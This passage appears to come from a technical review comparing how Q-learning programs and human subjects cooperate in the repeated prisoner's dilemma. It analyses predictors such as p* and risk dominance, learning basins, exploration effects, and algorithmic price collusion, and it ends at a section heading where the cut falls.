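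The pairs differed widely in how often they cooperated. At R = 40 and δ = 0.9, the baseline programs cooperated in 39% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation across pairs of 45 percentage points. That is close to the largest standard deviation possible with this average, so most pairs must have cooperated nearly always or nearly never.

These results held across all 75 combinations of memory length, learning rate and exploration that Kasberger and colleagues tried. In every combination, people cooperated more than the programs in over three-quarters of the games, and by 20 to 50 percentage points on average across all twelve games.

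### Scoring the predictors

The scores here are a new calculation from the rates published by Kasberger and colleagues, who did not score the predictors game by game. A game counts as cooperative if players cooperated in more than half of all rounds, and each predictor gets a point for every game it classifies correctly.

| Predictor | People | Programs, baseline | Programs, high exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
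| A cooperative equilibrium exists | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Cooperation is risk-dominant | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| p* is below the best-fitting cut-off | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Risk dominance classifies human behaviour fairly well, but it does no better than chance for programs. All its errors with programs occur in games where it predicts cooperation but the programs mostly defected. It does somewhat better if the threshold for cooperation is lowered to 10%, classifying the baseline programs correctly in nine games, compared with seven for the existence criterion.

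The comparison unfairly favors the bottom row, because its cut-off was chosen after seeing the results. The row still shows that a cut-off exists. For the programs it lies between 0.06 and 0.09, far below the one half that defines risk dominance. With high exploration, cooperation changes abruptly there, from 20% to 81%. The change is even sharper for high-exploration programs that remembered two or three rounds, which cooperated in at least 91% of rounds in the three safest games and in no more than 19% in any other.

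p* is much better at ranking the games by cooperation than at predicting the cut-off. The twelve games form 66 pairs. In 48 of them, one game has an R and a δ that are both at least as high as the other's, so any sensible measure would rank it as more cooperative. Only the other 18 pairs are informative, because one game has the higher reward and the other has the higher discount factor. The baseline programs never cooperated in either game of one such pair. Of the remaining 17, p* ranked 15 correctly. The distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold ranked only 10 correctly, as did the distance between δ and the existence threshold.

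The measures ranked differently for people, with p* right in 13 of the 18 pairs and the distance from the risk-dominance threshold right in 15. The difference is small, but it is consistent with the slightly worse forecasts that Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder got when they used p* in their learning model.

The sucker payoff S is 12 in all twelve games, so this experiment can't show whether programs respond to S, although S is what most clearly separates risk dominance and p* from the existence threshold.

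It also provides little evidence on whether the existence of a cooperative equilibrium predicts cooperation, because only one game (R = 32, δ = 0.5) lacks one. Kasberger and colleagues conclude that a cooperative equilibrium is necessary but not sufficient for their programs to cooperate. They have good evidence that it is not sufficient, since the programs failed to cooperate in several games that have one. But their evidence that it is necessary comes from a single game, which is also the least favourable to cooperation by every other measure.

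Their regression appears to overstate how much the existence of a cooperative equilibrium matters. Across baseline programs with all three memory lengths, a cooperative equilibrium is associated with 10.5 percentage points more cooperation, and risk dominance with a further 20.9 points. The published averages reproduce both numbers exactly if cooperation is classified as not risk-dominant in the games with R = 32 and δ = 0.9 or 0.95. But it is risk-dominant in both, since the threshold at R = 32 is δ = 0.82. When these games are classified correctly, the existence of a cooperative equilibrium alone adds nothing, and risk dominance adds 29 points.

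### Where p* misleads most

At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, people cooperated in 60% of rounds and programs in 0.35%. Changing the programs' initial estimates in five different ways left their cooperation rate between 0.25% and 0.5%. Giving them a longer memory raised it to 2% at most, and high exploration reduced it to zero.

One likely reason is that each program starts training with a partner that moves almost at random. Defecting against such a partner earns an average of 37.5 points a round, while cooperating earns 26, and the partner doesn't punish defection. Both programs are therefore likely to learn to defect. By the time exploration fades and partners' moves begin to depend on earlier rounds, most partners are defectors. Cooperating earns more than defecting only if at least 27% of partners are grim-trigger players, and at this stage there may be almost none.

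People start from a better position. In the 2011 experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette, 37% of them cooperated in the first round of their first repeated game at these payoffs. If most of those who cooperated were willing to keep cooperating with a cooperative partner, there were already enough such partners for cooperation to earn more than defection.

The second large miss is R = 32 with δ = 0.95. Cooperation is risk-dominant here and p* is only 0.10, yet with high exploration 92% of programs learned to always defect. Kasberger and colleagues find this notable because they take win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium in this game, but it is not one at R = 32 for any δ (see the first section).

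At R = 32, grim trigger is the only simple strategy with one-round memory that can support cooperation in equilibrium. The low p* is correct for grim trigger, but these programs almost never use that strategy to cooperate.

Using win-stay, lose-shift as the cooperative strategy in p* would correct the prediction at R = 32, where the adjusted p* is 1 for every δ, but it would create a worse error elsewhere. The adjusted p* is 0.58 for R = 48 with δ = 0.5 and 0.75 for R = 40 with δ = 0.95, so programs should cooperate more in the first game. With high exploration, they cooperated in 0% of rounds in the first game and 85% in the second.

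### What the programs learn instead

For programs that remember one round, the table of estimates directly shows the learned strategy. The shares below are for the baseline programs in the six games where they cooperated in more than 10% of rounds.

| Game | Always-defect | Win-shift, lose-shift | Win-stay, lose-shift | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 48, δ = 0.75 | 47% | 38% | 4% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
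| R = 32, δ = 0.95 | 34% | 2% | 10% | 17% | 9% | 28% |
| R = 40, δ = 0.9 | 43% | 7% | 18% | 7% | 6% | 18% |
| R = 48, δ = 0.9 | 3% | 56% | 15% | 8% | 11% | 7% |
| R = 40, δ = 0.95 | 23% | 9% | 18% | 19% | 13% | 18% |
| R = 48, δ = 0.95 | 3% | 64% | 10% | 6% | 7% | 10% |

People in the four new games mostly used grim trigger, tit-for-tat or close variants. These strategies accounted for 83% to 95% of the estimates, and neither win-stay, lose-shift nor win-shift, lose-shift appeared.

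Grim trigger is missing from the programs' table partly because of how Kasberger and colleagues classified the strategies. Some programs learned grim trigger but were not in its cooperative phase when training ended. They went on defecting, so the researchers counted them as permanent defectors. When two programs use grim trigger and one defects at random, cooperation stops until both happen to try cooperating in the same round. The programs did not start over, as people do with each new partner.

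In the four games with R of at least 40 and δ of at least 0.9, win-stay, lose-shift becomes the most common strategy once exploration is about five times the baseline, and win-shift, lose-shift eventually declines as exploration increases further. By contrast, a very low learning rate reduces cooperation. At a rate of 0.05, about 70% of programs in these games always defect, compared with around 20% at higher rates.

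With a memory of two or three rounds, programs mainly learn always-defect, tit-for-tat, or win-shift-lose-shift. Some use the one-round versions of the last two, and others use variants that look further back. Longer memory does not reliably increase cooperation. In the safest game, baseline cooperation fell from 60% to 49% with a two-round memory and to 46% with a three-round one.

### How two learners come to alternate

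Win-shift, lose-shift is never an equilibrium against itself. When two programs use it and alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, neither has a reason to cooperate when its strategy calls for it, because defecting would earn it 50 instead of R and both would defect in the next round either way.

Kasberger and colleagues explain how a pair can drift into it. Suppose both programs have been defecting. Each compares its estimates of the value of defecting and of cooperating after mutual defection. The estimate for defecting may start too high, because a partner that explores a lot often cooperates and can be exploited. As exploration fades, defecting earns only 25 and its estimate falls. If it drops below the estimate for cooperating, the program tries cooperation.

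If only one program switches to cooperating, it earns 12 and soon switches back. But if both switch at around the same time, each earns R and raises its estimate of the value of cooperating. Both programs still defect after mutual cooperation but now cooperate after mutual defection, so they alternate between the two.

The cycle lasts only if each program continues to undervalue exploiting its partner. At R = 48 and δ = 0.95, each program in an alternating pair earns a discounted total of 735.9 points, counted from a round of mutual cooperation. Defecting in that round would bring 737.9, only 2 more. But defecting alone would put the program in a situation it has rarely seen since the cycle began. Its estimate of that situation's value may still date from the time of mutual defection, when future play was worth 500 points. The correct value is now 724.1. As long as the estimate is more than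 2.1 points too low, the program wrongly values cooperating above defecting.

Each visit to this situation corrects 15% of the error. If the estimate starts at 500 and the other entries in the table are already accurate, exploiting the partner looks better only after 29 visits. This falls to 17 visits at R = 40 and 8 at R = 32, because exploiting the partner is more profitable when R is lower. These figures fit the table, where win-shift, lose-shift is common only at R = 48. They also fit the fact that the strategy becomes less common with high exploration, which gives programs more chances to correct the estimate.

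At R = 48, the baseline programs cooperated less when δ rose from 0.9 to 0.95, although p* fell. The cycle also explains this drop, because the share using win-shift, lose-shift rose from 56% to 64%, and two programs using it cannot cooperate more than half the time.

Q-learning can also lead to cooperation without errors of this kind. Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners can learn win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that sustains cooperation in every round.

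### Learning with strangers

People in the laboratory changed partners after each repeated game, while the programs had one partner throughout. Kasberger and colleagues therefore trained programs under two more arrangements. In both, a repeated game ended with probability 1 − δ, after which a new one began, and the programs could learn a separate opening move.

When the same two programs played game after game together, cooperation stayed close to the baseline. When programs met partners drawn from a group of ten, cooperation fell below 10% in ten of the twelve games. The exceptions were the games at δ = 0.95 with R = 40 and R = 48. At R = 48 and δ = 0.9, where p* is 0.06, people cooperated in 89% of rounds under similar matching. The original comparison, which used fixed partners for the programs, had therefore understated the gap between people and programs.

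Win-shift, lose-shift also disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger. A plausible reason is that two programs can start cooperating by chance and then reinforce each other's behaviour, but in a group of ten the next partner has probably not made the same change. New games also let grim-trigger players cooperate again after a defection, which they could not do before. Restarts can't be the whole explanation, though, because win-stay, lose-shift and win-shift, lose-shift remained the main cooperative strategies when the same two programs restarted repeatedly.

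Kasberger and colleagues caution that training also took longer in the larger groups, because all ten programs had to settle, and that this may explain some of the difference.

None of this changes p*, which depends only on the payoffs and δ. If a game counts as cooperative when cooperation reaches 10%, the cut-off in p* that best separates cooperative games from the rest is between 0.16 and 0.22 for programs with a fixed partner, and between 0.045 and 0.06 for programs that play strangers. So even for one learning rule with one set of parameters, there is no single value of p* at which cooperation begins.

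### A cut-off that depends on the learner

Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried to calculate where the cut-off should be. He simulated pairs of Q-learners that remembered one round and explored at a constant rate between 1% and 10%. He counted a pair's strategies as cooperative if they restored cooperation after mutual defection and never left one player cooperating repeatedly while the other defected. A pair using win-stay, lose-shift meets this definition, but a pair using grim trigger does not.

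The calculation nevertheless starts from grim trigger. It imagines a large population in which a share x of players use grim trigger and the rest always defect, with more successful strategies spreading. The population moves towards cooperation when x is above p* and towards defection when x is below it. The speed of this movement is proportional to

x(1−x)(x−p*).

Schaefer compares the population to a ball on a hill whose top is at p*, with full cooperation at the bottom of one side and full defection at the bottom of the other. The ball gains more kinetic energy if it rolls down the side with the longer drop. His measure, the kinetic log-ratio, compares the drop towards cooperation with the drop towards defection.

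Adding up the speeds on each side of p* gives the ratio of the two drops:

(1−p*)³(1+p*) / [p*³(2−p*)].

The ratio is 1 when p* is one half, so the two drops are equal exactly at the risk-dominance threshold. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75 it is about 14, and at R = 32 with the same δ it is about 0.02.

Schaefer argues that this ratio contains more information than p* because it accounts for the strength of the pull on each side. But when both drops are computed from the same two-strategy game, the ratio depends only on p*, so the two measures always rank games in the same order.

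What is new is the level the ratio has to reach. In the simulations, cooperative strategies began to emerge when it approached

[δ/(1−δ)] × K(α) × ε,

where ε is the exploration rate and K(α) is a correction that depends on the learning rate α, which Schaefer estimated from the simulations. For a given learning rate, doubling the exploration rate doubles the required ratio. The requirement also rises with δ, although a higher δ improves the ratio itself.

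The existence threshold still affected how steeply the share of cooperative strategies rose around this frontier. The rise was gradual when δ was only a little above the threshold and sharp when δ exceeded it by more than about 0.5.

To apply the frontier to people, Schaefer dropped the terms for learning rate and exploration, leaving δ/(1−δ). The cut-off for p* is then 0.50 for δ = 0.5, 0.40 for δ = 0.75, 0.31 for δ = 0.9 and 0.25 for δ = 0.95. He found that the frontier also predicted where people begin to cooperate in the data that Dal Bó and Fréchette had pooled. For the twelve games above, this simplified version makes the same predictions as risk dominance, so it would not explain why the programs defected in so many of them. The full version might explain this, but it requires a fixed exploration rate, and exploration in the programs that Kasberger and colleagues trained shrinks towards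 zero.

Schaefer also compared the Q-learners with people playing under similar conditions. The correlation between their cooperation rates was consistently above 0.8. This shows that the programs tended to cooperate more in the games where people did, but not that the two cooperated at similar rates. Across the twelve games above, the correlation between people and the baseline programs is 0.87, even though the programs cooperated 29 percentage points less on average.

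### Updating one action or both

In *Lab to algorithms* (2024), Boczoń, Vespa and Wilson tested p* directly on Q-learners. Their agents distinguished only two internal states, compared with four for a program that remembers the whole last round. According to Kasberger and colleagues, the two-state agents also cooperated less as p* rose, so the direction of the relationship does not depend on one way of representing the past.

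Boczoń, Vespa and Wilson also found that agents cooperated more under asynchronous updating than under synchronous updating. In asynchronous updating, the standard method described in the first section, an agent changes only the estimate for the action it took. In synchronous updating, it also works out what the other action would have earned and changes that estimate too.

To see why this can happen, suppose two agents with no memory that give no weight to the future are both cooperating at R = 40. Each values cooperating at 40 and defecting at 25, an estimate from earlier rounds when both defected. An asynchronous agent that keeps cooperating does not update its estimate of 25, so cooperation still looks better. A synchronous agent calculates that defecting against a cooperator would have earned 50, so its estimate for defecting soon rises above 40 and it defects.

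Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, found the same contrast in a simulated market. When their pricing programs gave no weight to future profits, synchronous updating produced competitive prices, while asynchronous updating could lead to near-monopoly prices.

Later punishment cannot deter programs that ignore the future, so these high prices did not result from a cooperative equilibrium. Asynchronous learners can therefore cooperate without one. The programs that Kasberger and colleagues trained also updated asynchronously, which tends to produce more cooperation, but they defected in most of the twelve games.

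## Which equilibria learning can reach, and from where

At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, p* is only 0.27, yet nearly all the Q-learning programs that Kasberger and colleagues trained on this game ended up defecting. This is possible because p* describes a range of beliefs and depends only on the payoffs and δ. Whether a program ends up defecting depends on the learning basin of always-defect, the set of starting points from which learning ends there. As well as the payoffs and δ, that basin depends on how the program learns, which strategies it can represent and what estimates it starts with.

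### One game, two basins

To see how far apart the two basins can be, suppose agents distinguish only whether both players cooperated in the last round or at least one defected. Each agent then has four strategies: always defect, grim trigger, always cooperate, and cooperate only after a defection.

*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) analyses agents of this kind that learn in batches. During a batch, both agents keep their strategies fixed, apart from some exploration, and estimate the value of each action. Between batches, each agent either switches to the best reply to its partner's strategy or, with some probability, keeps its old strategy for another batch. Because strategies don't change within a batch, the moving-target problem doesn't arise there.

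At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, with very little exploration, the best reply to grim trigger is grim trigger, and the best reply to each of the other three strategies is always-defect. If one agent switches first, it adopts grim trigger when its partner is using grim trigger and always-defect otherwise, and the pair settles on that strategy. If all starting strategies are equally likely, the partner is using grim trigger a quarter of the time, so grim trigger's learning basin is 1/4 and always-defect's is 3/4. Including cases where both agents switch at once doesn't change these totals. The belief basin of always-defect, however, is only 0.27.

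The learning basins are the same for any payoffs and δ at which both equilibria exist. At R = 32 and δ = 0.75, p* is 0.81, but always-defect's learning basin is still 3/4. This is because an agent that switches completely to its best reply responds only to which action is better, not to how much better it is, which is what p* measures.

### Where mutual learning can stop

An agent that remembers both players' last moves has sixteen strategies instead of four. When both agents use the same strategy, learning can stop at always-defect or, if δ is high enough, at grim trigger or win-stay-lose-shift. Usui and Ueda derived these three equilibria but left open whether two different strategies could be best replies to each other. According to Martucci and colleagues, the three symmetric equilibria are the only ones.

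Janusz Meylahn's *Quantifying the likelihood of learning collusive strategy equilibria* (2025) provides a rule, which Martucci and colleagues restate, for how likely learning is to stop at each equilibrium when agents switch completely between batches. If we draw an arrow from each strategy to its best reply, the probability of ending at a given equilibrium from a random start is the share of strategies whose arrows eventually lead there.

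Applying this rule to the sixteen memory-one strategies, again with very little exploration, gives the following counts.

| Game | p* | Lead to always-defect | Lead to grim trigger | Lead to win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 32, δ = 0.75 | 0.81 | 15 | 1 | not an equilibrium |
| R = 40, δ = 0.75 | 0.27 | 13 | 1 | 2 |
| R = 32, δ = 0.95 | 0.10 | 15 | 1 | not an equilibrium |
| R = 48, δ = 0.95 | 0.03 | 13 | 1 | 2 |

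Always-defect has by far the largest learning basin in all four games. At R = 40, even tit-for-tat leads to always-defect, because the best reply to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate, and the best reply to always cooperating is to always defect. Only grim trigger itself leads to grim trigger. Win-stay, lose-shift attracts one other strategy, its mirror image, which cooperates only when the players' last moves differed.

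The number of strategies in each basin changes only when win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium. At R = 32, raising δ from 0.75 to 0.95 reduces p* from 0.81 to 0.10, but no strategy moves from one basin to another. Ranking games by p* can also put them in the wrong order. p* is lower at R = 32 and δ = 0.95 than at R = 40 and δ = 0.75, but more strategies lead to defection in the first game.

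These counts assume that an agent learns its partner's strategy well enough to find the best reply. Ordinary Q-learning may not find it, even against a partner whose strategy never changes. In one simulation, Usui and Ueda paired a learner with a fixed grim-trigger player at T = 6, R = 4, P = 1, S = 0 and δ = 0.2. Because δ was below the existence threshold of 0.4, the learner should have defected, but it learned grim trigger instead.

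This happened because the partner never returned to cooperation after the learner's first defection, so the learner experienced defecting on a cooperator only once. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a starting estimate of zero, one such experience raises the estimated value of defecting to 1.2, far below the true value of 6.25. The estimate for continued cooperation could meanwhile rise to 5. When the partner erred 1% of the time, mutual cooperation sometimes resumed, so the learner gained more experience of defecting on a cooperator and learned to always defect.

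### A folk theorem for learners

*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that learning agents can settle on nearly every outcome that the classical folk theorem allows. The agents remember a fixed number of recent rounds and learn either by Q-learning or by one of several rules that gradually shift probability towards strategies that have earned more.

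The proof has two main steps. First, if players are patient enough, then for any combination of payoffs that the classical theorem covers, some *strict* equilibrium gives payoffs as close to it as desired. In a strict equilibrium, a player who departs from her strategy after any history does strictly worse. The strategies may require a long memory, but always a finite one.

The second step uses the gap that strictness creates between the best action and the next best. If the agents' estimates are close enough to their equilibrium values, the errors are too small to change which action looks best. The agents therefore play the equilibrium strategies, and the payoffs move the estimates closer to the correct values. A small enough learning rate makes it unlikely that a run of exploratory moves will move the estimates out of this region. For any probability below one, Q-learners whose estimates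 start close enough to the equilibrium values will keep to the equilibrium strategies forever with at least that probability.

Some equilibria leave much more room for error than others. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, errors below 6.5 points can't reverse the ranking of two actions under always-defect or grim trigger, but under win-stay, lose-shift the limit is 0.625 points. These margins are for staying near an equilibrium, and the full set of starting points from which learning reaches it could be much larger.

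This is again an existence result. It guarantees some learning basin for mutual cooperation and for the unequal arrangement in which one player always cooperates and the other defects every third round. Always-defect also has a basin because it is a strict equilibrium. Predicting which of these outcomes will occur therefore requires information about the basins' sizes. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues suggest that relative basin size could be used to select among equilibria, but they leave the question to future work.

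The paper's conclusion that standard learning algorithms are "prone to discover" the basins around these equilibria goes further than its theorem, which assumes that agents start inside a basin. The theorem doesn't estimate how likely agents are to reach one from random or zero starting values.

The guarantee is also weaker for the rules that shift probabilities gradually, because the agents learn to behave as they would in the equilibrium but may not learn the threats that support it. If neither agent ever defects, an agent's response to defection has no effect on its payoff, so learning does not correct it.

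Clemens Possnig, a co-author of the paper, has studied which equilibria are stable under learning in markets where firms repeatedly compete on price. According to Martucci and colleagues, his 2026 paper approximates learning by a differential equation and derives conditions on the market, and on what firms can observe, under which learning moves towards competitive or collusive equilibria. Such conditions can narrow down which equilibria attract nearby learners, but they are local, and two stable equilibria can have basins of attraction of very different sizes.

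### From always-defect to win-stay, lose-shift

Bertrand and colleagues identified starting values from which Q-learners leave always-defect and learn to cooperate. Their proof concerns self-play, where both players use the same table of estimates. It also requires δ to be high enough for win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium.

In the simplest version there is no exploration, and the players start after a round of mutual defection. Defection has the higher estimate in every situation, so the initial strategy is always-defect. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, the theorem requires the other starting estimates to satisfy these conditions:

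- The value of cooperating after mutual defection is between 100 and 125.7.
- The value of cooperating after mutual cooperation is between 125.7 and 160, and is higher than the value of defecting after mutual defection.

The lowest limit, 100, is the value of permanent mutual defection, and the highest, 160, is the value of permanent mutual cooperation. The middle one, 125.7, is the value of defecting after mutual cooperation when the players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

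Suppose the starting estimates are 110 for cooperating and 130 for defecting after mutual defection, and 140 and 150 after mutual cooperation. With a learning rate of 0.15, learning goes through three phases.

1. Both players defect, and each round brings the estimate for defecting closer to its true value of 100. After 29 rounds it falls below 110, and both players switch to cooperating after mutual defection.
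2. They now use win-shift, lose-shift (which Bertrand and colleagues call lose-shift), alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Each time they defect after mutual cooperation, the estimate for doing so falls. After three cycles it has gone from 150 to 137, below the 140 for cooperating.
3. The players now cooperate after mutual cooperation too, which makes their strategy win-stay, lose-shift. The estimate for continued cooperation rises towards 160, and without exploration nothing causes them to defect again.

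The starting values are optimistic because cooperating after mutual defection is worth only 87 against a permanent defector. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection started at 95 instead of 110, the estimate for defecting would never fall below it, and the players would defect forever. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation started at 120 instead of 140, they would reach win-shift, lose-shift and stay there, because the estimate for defecting would level off at 125.7, above 120. Pairs of programs with the same payoffs, δ and learning rate can therefore end up cooperating in every round, in half of the rounds or in none, depending on their starting estimates.

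Self-play matters because it makes both players switch to cooperating at the same time. With separate tables, one agent would usually switch first and earn 12 instead of 40. If it valued the resulting situation at 100, its estimate for cooperating would drop from 110 to about 107. This is below its estimate for defecting, so it would defect again.

Bertrand and colleagues describe self-play as the main limitation of their analysis. They cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which separate learners still mostly played win-stay, lose-shift. But the separate learners that Kasberger and colleagues trained almost never cooperated at R = 40 and δ = 0.75, whatever their starting estimates. Random moves early in training probably overwrote those estimates before they had much effect.

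Another version of the theorem covers learners that explore. If the exploration and learning rates are small enough, learners with suitable starting values reach either win-stay, lose-shift or win-shift, lose-shift with high probability. The theorem counts both as cooperative, although win-shift, lose-shift is not an equilibrium. In simulations with 100 runs for each pair of rates, cooperation was most likely when both rates were low. No run led to cooperation when the exploration rate was 0.2, which is too high for win-stay, lose-shift to remain an equilibrium in the simulated game.

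Optimistic estimates need not be chosen by hand. Bertrand and colleagues suggest first training the program with both players moving at random. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, this would give estimates of 150 for defecting and 138.5 for cooperating in every situation. Both are well above the 100 that mutual defection is really worth. (The 138.5 is too high for the theorem's first condition, so these values may lead to cooperation but the proof doesn't cover them.)

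A deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network, trained in a similar way, first against a random opponent for 500 iterations and then against itself with declining exploration. It reached win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations.

### Switching gradually

In the four-strategy example, an agent that switched adopted its new strategy all at once. Martucci and colleagues also studied agents that move their stored values a fraction α of the way towards their new estimates after each batch. Setting α = 1 gives complete switching. With a smaller α, an agent may need many batches before a different action has the highest value.

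They proved that, with long enough batches, these agents reach an equilibrium with high probability in any game where a series of best replies, made by one agent at a time, can lead from every starting point to an equilibrium. Changing α affects which equilibrium the agents reach, but not which equilibria exist.

Suppose one agent starts with always-defect and the other with grim trigger, at R = 40 and δ = 0.75. Each agent's best reply is the strategy its partner is using, so the outcome depends on which agent switches first. Once the defector has learned its partner's strategy, it finds that cooperating after mutual cooperation is worth 35 points more than defecting. The grim-trigger agent finds that defecting is worth 13 points more than cooperating. If α is very small, the values move smoothly towards these targets, and the defector's move faster because its target is larger.

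For example, the defector might initially value defecting 20 points above cooperating, while its partner values cooperating 10 points above defecting. The defector has the larger difference to close, but it still switches first because 20/35 is less than 10/13. Both agents then use grim trigger. If all initial differences are equally likely, they both end up using grim trigger from this pair of strategies 81% of the time, compared with 50% when agents switch completely.

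The 35 and 13 are the same advantage and cost that determine p*. When exploration is negligible, grim trigger's chance of winning from this starting pair is therefore

1 − p*/[2(1−p*)] if p* is below one half, and (1−p*)/(2p*) if it is above.

| Game | p* | Complete switching | Very gradual switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 32, δ = 0.75 | 0.81 | 50% | 12% |
| R = 40, δ = 0.5 | 0.72 | 50% | 19% |
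| R = 48, δ = 0.5 | 0.38 | 50% | 69% |
| R = 40, δ = 0.75 | 0.27 | 50% | 81% |
| R = 48, δ = 0.95 | 0.03 | 50% | 99% |

From this starting pair, gradual learners are more likely to end up with grim trigger than with always-defect exactly when grim trigger is risk-dominant. They hold no beliefs about their partners, but the size of a potential gain determines how quickly they act on it. (If the starting values themselves are random, small differences are more common than large ones. This would lower the 81% to about 78% but leave the dividing line at p* = 0.5.)

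This starting pair accounts for only two of the sixteen possible combinations of strategies. Martucci and colleagues proved that grim trigger's learning basin across all sixteen is between 1/16 and 3/4, whatever the value of α. The lower bound comes from the one combination in which both agents already use grim trigger. The basin can't exceed 3/4 because four combinations always lead to permanent defection. In those four, both agents start by defecting after mutual cooperation, and neither ever has reason to change.

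With complete switching, the basin is 1/4, so gradual switching could make it much smaller or much larger. In the limit of very patient agents and very little exploration, the researchers narrowed this range for some payoffs. When T = 1, S = 0 and 3P + R > 2, the guaranteed minimum can be as high as 3/8, and the maximum is 11/16. None of the three rewards used above satisfies this condition after rescaling.

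Martucci and colleagues also simulated 2,000 learning runs for each combination of settings, using exact values instead of estimates from finite batches. Gradual switching enlarged whichever basin the value differences favoured. In one setting, grim trigger's basin grew by nearly 150%, which would take it from 25% to about 62%.

All of this applies only when both equilibria exist, and exploration limits the range of δ in which they do. For T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.2, S = 0 and an exploration rate of 0.2, there are three regimes:

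| δ | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.34 | Always-defect |
| 0.34 to 0.96 | Always-defect and grim trigger |
| Above 0.96 | Always-defect |

Very patient agents can't sustain cooperation. When δ is this high, the best reply to grim trigger is to always cooperate, even after a defection, because the partner will eventually cooperate by chance and mutual cooperation will resume. Grim trigger is therefore no longer an equilibrium. Always cooperating isn't one either, because the best reply to a partner who always cooperates is to always defect. (The paper's introduction describes this regime as one of unique cooperation, which contradicts its proposition.) With the T, P and S used in the previous sections, the upper regime does not occur at any of the three rewards. As the exploration rate goes to zero, the lower boundary on δ approaches the ordinary existence threshold and the upper one approaches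 1.

The four-strategy model shows that p* can govern a learning basin. But the model leaves out tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift, so the formula may not hold for agents with a full one-round memory.

### Which strategies resist any invasion

A basin's size also depends on which rival strategies are available. Dal Bó and Pujals (2018), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, asked which strategies keep a sizeable basin whatever the rivals are. They studied evolution in a large population rather than learning by a pair of agents. In their model, strategies that earn more than average spread, and the players are very patient and occasionally make unintended moves.

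In their definition, a strategy has a uniformly large basin if invaders must exceed some fixed share of the population, say 5%, to displace it. The same share must apply to every finite mix of invading strategies, as long as players are patient enough and mistakes are rare enough. "Large" means only that the basin doesn't shrink towards zero, so it could still be well under half.

Grim trigger does not have a uniformly large basin. To prove this, Dal Bó and Pujals compared it with a variant that forgives mutual defection in the first round. The two strategies behave differently only if both players defect by mistake in that round. Grim trigger then defects forever, while the variant starts over as grim trigger, so from that point the comparison is between always-defect and grim trigger.

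If we ignore later mistakes, grim trigger can therefore withstand a share p* of forgiving players. At R = 40, this share is 27% at δ = 0.75, 5% at δ = 0.95 and about 1% at δ = 0.99. Greater patience makes it easier for grim trigger to displace always-defect, but also for a more forgiving strategy to displace grim trigger. Always-defect and all other strategies that never forgive also lack a uniformly large basin.

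Win-stay, lose-shift has a uniformly large basin if 2R > T + P. This condition is equivalent to the strategy being an equilibrium for some δ below 1, and it rules out R = 32. Mistakes must also be very rare compared with the chance that the game ends. In the proof, the permitted error rate shrinks with the square of 1 − δ. More generally, if a strategy treats the two players' defections alike and has a uniformly large basin, players using it must cooperate almost all the time in the limit, after any history.

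This ranking differs from that of Martucci and colleagues, in whose results grim trigger's basin can be as large as 3/4. Their agents have only four strategies, none of which can forgive a mutual defection in the first round while punishing later ones. The evolutionary result also does not match experiments, in which people rarely use win-stay, lose-shift. Dal Bó and Pujals acknowledge this and suggest testing whether the strategy survives invasions once it is common.

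They also proved that comparing strategies two at a time can be misleading. In one construction, a strategy that always cooperates with itself takes over the population when it faces either of two rivals alone, even if it starts out rare. But a small invasion by both rivals together can displace it, because each rival earns much more against the other than against its own kind. Because p* compares only grim trigger and always-defect, even a very low value does not guarantee that cooperation has a large basin of attraction once other strategies are available.

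## Learners that never stop exploring

Learning basins describe where learning ends, so they apply only to programs that eventually settle on one pair of strategies, as programs do when their exploration fades. If programs keep exploring at a constant rate, random moves keep disturbing their estimates, and a run of such moves eventually pushes them out of any equilibrium they have reached. A pair might cooperate for a million rounds, defect for the next two million and then start cooperating again. The relevant measure for these programs is the share of time they spend cooperating.

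Meylahn and Schäfer studied this question in Q-learners with a one-round memory. They note that it also matters to regulators, since the harm from high prices depends on how long the prices last. They proved that, if the learning rate is low enough, the learners keep returning to every pair of strategies in which each strategy is the best reply to some strategy. These pairs include mutual always-defect and, whenever it is an equilibrium, mutual win-stay, lose-shift.

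From simulations, they also conjecture that each pair of strategies ends up being played a fixed share of the time, whatever the starting estimates. If so, learning basins stop mattering in the very long run. Even the theorem guarantees its result only for very low learning rates, no higher than about 0.00033 at any discount factor they simulated, but the programs in their main simulations had learning rates of 0.1 to 0.2.

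### Cooperation as a leftover of early learning

Constant exploration also bears on a dispute about earlier simulations. The economist Xavier Lambin argued in *Less than meets the eye* (2024), and in earlier work with Ibrahim Abada, that much of the apparent cooperation between programs arises because both explore heavily at first and hardly at all later. They can stop exploring while their estimates are still wrong, and an error that favours cooperation then lasts indefinitely. On this view, even behaviour that looks like punishment for defection may be an accident of training.

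In the simplest example, the agents have no memory, so they can't retaliate. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, show that two such Q-learners can cooperate forever once exploration has stopped, even if they value future payoffs. If their estimates for defecting are too low at that point, neither agent ever defects again, so neither corrects the error.

Lambin emphasized that both programs explore at the same time. If only one explores, it can learn that defecting is profitable, and its partner's estimate of the value of cooperating then falls. Xu and Zhao report that he found play reached the competitive outcome when an established firm had stopped exploring before a rival entered the market.

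In Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations of agents that never stop exploring, cooperation disappeared in some games, but agents cooperated most of the time in others. This suggests that cooperation is not always just an error preserved by fading exploration.

### The weakest point of an equilibrium

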